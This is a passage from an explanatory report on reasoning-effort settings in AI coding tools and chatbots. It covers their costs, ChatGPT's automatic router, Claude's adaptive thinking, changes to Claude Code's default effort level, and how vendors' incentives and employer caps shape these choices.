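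A customer with many similar tasks can measure the average benefit of more effort. At GPT-5.6-sol's average costs from the previous sections ($0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high), running 100 past tasks at both levels would cost $151. If low effort were good enough, using it instead of extra-high would recover that money after 156 more tasks. Anthropic recommends such comparisons when customers move to a new model. A programmer with a few unusual bugs a week doesn't have enough similar tasks to learn much this way.

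### What sellers gain from more or less reasoning

The company behind a coding tool has much more data than any one user. It can test every effort level on thousands of tasks and measure how long people wait. Most people keep the default setting, so choosing it well may help more of them than offering a good menu of settings.

The objection is that the company's interests can differ from the user's. Sun and colleagues point to work on the moral hazard of charging by the token, where the seller earns more if the model reasons more and the buyer can't audit the reasoning. With subscriptions, the company can earn more if the model reasons less. Suppose computing costs a company half of what it charges for tokens, and a request is priced at 10 cents at medium effort and 20 cents at high. If the customer pays by the token, the company makes a profit of 5 cents at medium effort and 10 cents at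 high. If the customer has a subscription, the request costs the company those same amounts and brings in no extra revenue. Usage limits complicate this, because a subscriber who reaches the limit may buy a larger plan.

This is why the March change made some subscribers suspicious. Nolan reports widespread speculation that Anthropic, which had suffered outages and tightened its limits during busy hours, was short of computing power. A company spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades its models to cope with demand. The change would have saved computing power whatever the motive, so it can't show whether Anthropic was mainly responding to complaints about frozen screens or to its own costs. The return to high effort suggests that the fear of losing customers limits how far a company can cut reasoning.

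### Automatic switching in ChatGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it centred ChatGPT on a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each request. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the choice depended on the type and complexity of the request, whether the task needed tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard". The router also learned from users' behaviour. In principle, automatic routing spared users a choice that most had no good way to make.

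The router's mistakes were hard for users to understand because the same product could seem clever on one question and careless on the next. The founder of a software company told Fortune (2025), "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing. Within days, it also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most to want Auto (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

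In December 2025, OpenAI kept the router for paying customers but turned it off for free users and made a fast model their default. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. But fewer people used ChatGPT each day, apparently because they preferred speed to better answers. Many other things can affect daily use, so this is weak evidence about the router.

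On March 17, 2026, OpenAI made automatic switching less prominent in ChatGPT by moving it to a settings page, where it was called "Auto-switch to Thinking". According to the announcement, reposted in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), the main menu offered paying users Instant, Thinking and Pro, and automatic switching stayed on for people whose last chat had used it. By October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described reasoning levels that users could select, from Instant to Extra High, and did not mention automatic switching among that month's changes.

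The product still makes part of the choice. In ChatGPT's Work mode, OpenAI offers "Power presets" that combine a model with an effort level. When GPT-6.1 Terra arrived in October, OpenAI warned that some subscribers might see Terra at medium effort in a preset that previously used GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Someone who uses the presets may therefore get a different model and effort level without changing anything.

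### Adaptive thinking in Claude

With Anthropic's adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same model handles every request and decides whether to reason and for how long. It can decide again after each tool result, so unlike a router, it doesn't have to judge the whole task from the opening request. For example, an agent could open a file without reasoning and then think at length about an unexpected error.

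The effort level the user sets influences these decisions. In the version that Anthropic described in mid-2026, at high effort Claude almost always reasoned, at medium it could skip reasoning on simple requests, and at low it kept reasoning to a minimum. Users could also influence a single turn by writing "Answer directly without deliberating", but Anthropic warned that the exact wording could change the effect and recommended adjusting the effort level first.

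Adaptive thinking has since replaced the older method of setting a fixed budget of reasoning tokens. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* says that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject requests that set such a budget. Developers could turn reasoning off completely on those models, but Anthropic no longer allows this on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, although those two models can still skip reasoning on a simple step. Developers have therefore lost a direct way to limit reasoning, apart from capping the whole response, and depend more on the model's judgement.

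A model may misjudge how much reasoning a task needs. In the trial by Sun and colleagues, models were poor at choosing an effort level from a task description, and a bug that looks simple can mislead a model even after it has opened the first few files. Anthropic's guides to adaptive thinking give no figures for how often Claude reasons too much or too little. Adaptive thinking may have lasted longer than OpenAI's router partly because users could still adjust it. If Claude reasons too little, they can raise the effort level without having to work out which model answered.

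### A second move to medium

Anthropic has changed Claude Code's default several times since April, usually when it released a new model:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Default effort in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | High |
| March 4 | Opus 4.6 | Medium |
| April 7 | Opus 4.6 | High |
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 | Extra-high |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 | Medium |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which came out between the last two rows, both default to high. The setting names don't show some of what changed, because Anthropic sets the scale separately for each model. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 at high uses about as many tokens on coding tasks as Opus 4.7 did at extra-high, and performs better.

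Anthropic gives a similar reason for returning the default to medium. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort in Anthropic's coding tests, with fewer steps and fewer tokens. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the new model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. A company that only wanted to sell as many tokens as possible would probably not have lowered the default, although a cheaper model can also attract customers.

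Judging by the comparison with Opus 5, people who upgrade and accept the default probably don't lose quality. But programmers who already use Opus 5.5 still give up some quality by keeping the default. In the CursorBench results described earlier, the model scored 3.5 points lower at medium effort, the default, than at high. Users objected to the same kind of trade-off in March, when the model was weaker.

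Claude Code used to save one effort level for all models and now saves one for each. According to Anthropic, a user who saved high under the old system will start at medium on Opus 5.5 until they choose again. Defaults also differ between products. Sonnet 5.5 starts at medium in Claude Code but at high in the API, so a developer who has set nothing may see the same model behave differently in the two.

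There is little public data on which levels programmers choose. The most relevant evidence is Anthropic's statement that most users kept medium in March, but Anthropic gave no numbers. WinCentral reports that OpenAI dropped a light reasoning mode from ChatGPT in June because fewer than 1% of paying subscribers used it, but most of them were probably not programming. Free ChatGPT users seem to have disliked waiting, while many Claude Code users disliked the loss of quality. A default that works for casual questions may therefore be wrong for programming, even at the same company.

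### One preference or a policy for each task?

Anthropic advises Claude Code users to leave the setting alone most of the time. Hallie writes that the default reflects what most people would want to spend on a task. She recommends changing it if someone strongly prefers speed or thoroughness, and treating that choice as a general preference based on the kind of work they do. Li and Wang instead want a policy that gives every request its own budget.

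The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the advice is for different people. Hallie is writing for programmers who would have to choose the setting by hand, which takes time. At the average wage for software developers, $71.20 an hour, five seconds spent choosing costs about 10 cents, more than many short requests cost in total. For a long agent run, the cheapest and most expensive levels may differ by a dollar or more, so those five seconds are worth spending if the programmer can tell which level the task needs.

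Li and Wang's controller would choose the setting automatically, so it wouldn't take up the programmer's time. Anthropic similarly advises developers who build products on its API to consider adjusting effort to the complexity of each task. Changing the effort level mid-conversation used to invalidate some or all of the prompt cache, so the next request could cost much more. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and some other recent models now accept a new level with an individual message and keep the cache.

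Employers can also make part of the decision. According to Anthropic, an organization using Claude Code can set a default effort level for its default model and cap the levels its programmers may use. A cap protects the budget in a way that a programmer's preference can't, and it is a simple version of the company limits that Li and Wang want their controller to follow. Unlike their controller, though, a cap doesn't distinguish between tasks, so a programmer who needs maximum effort to investigate an outage faces the same limit as one who is renaming a variable.
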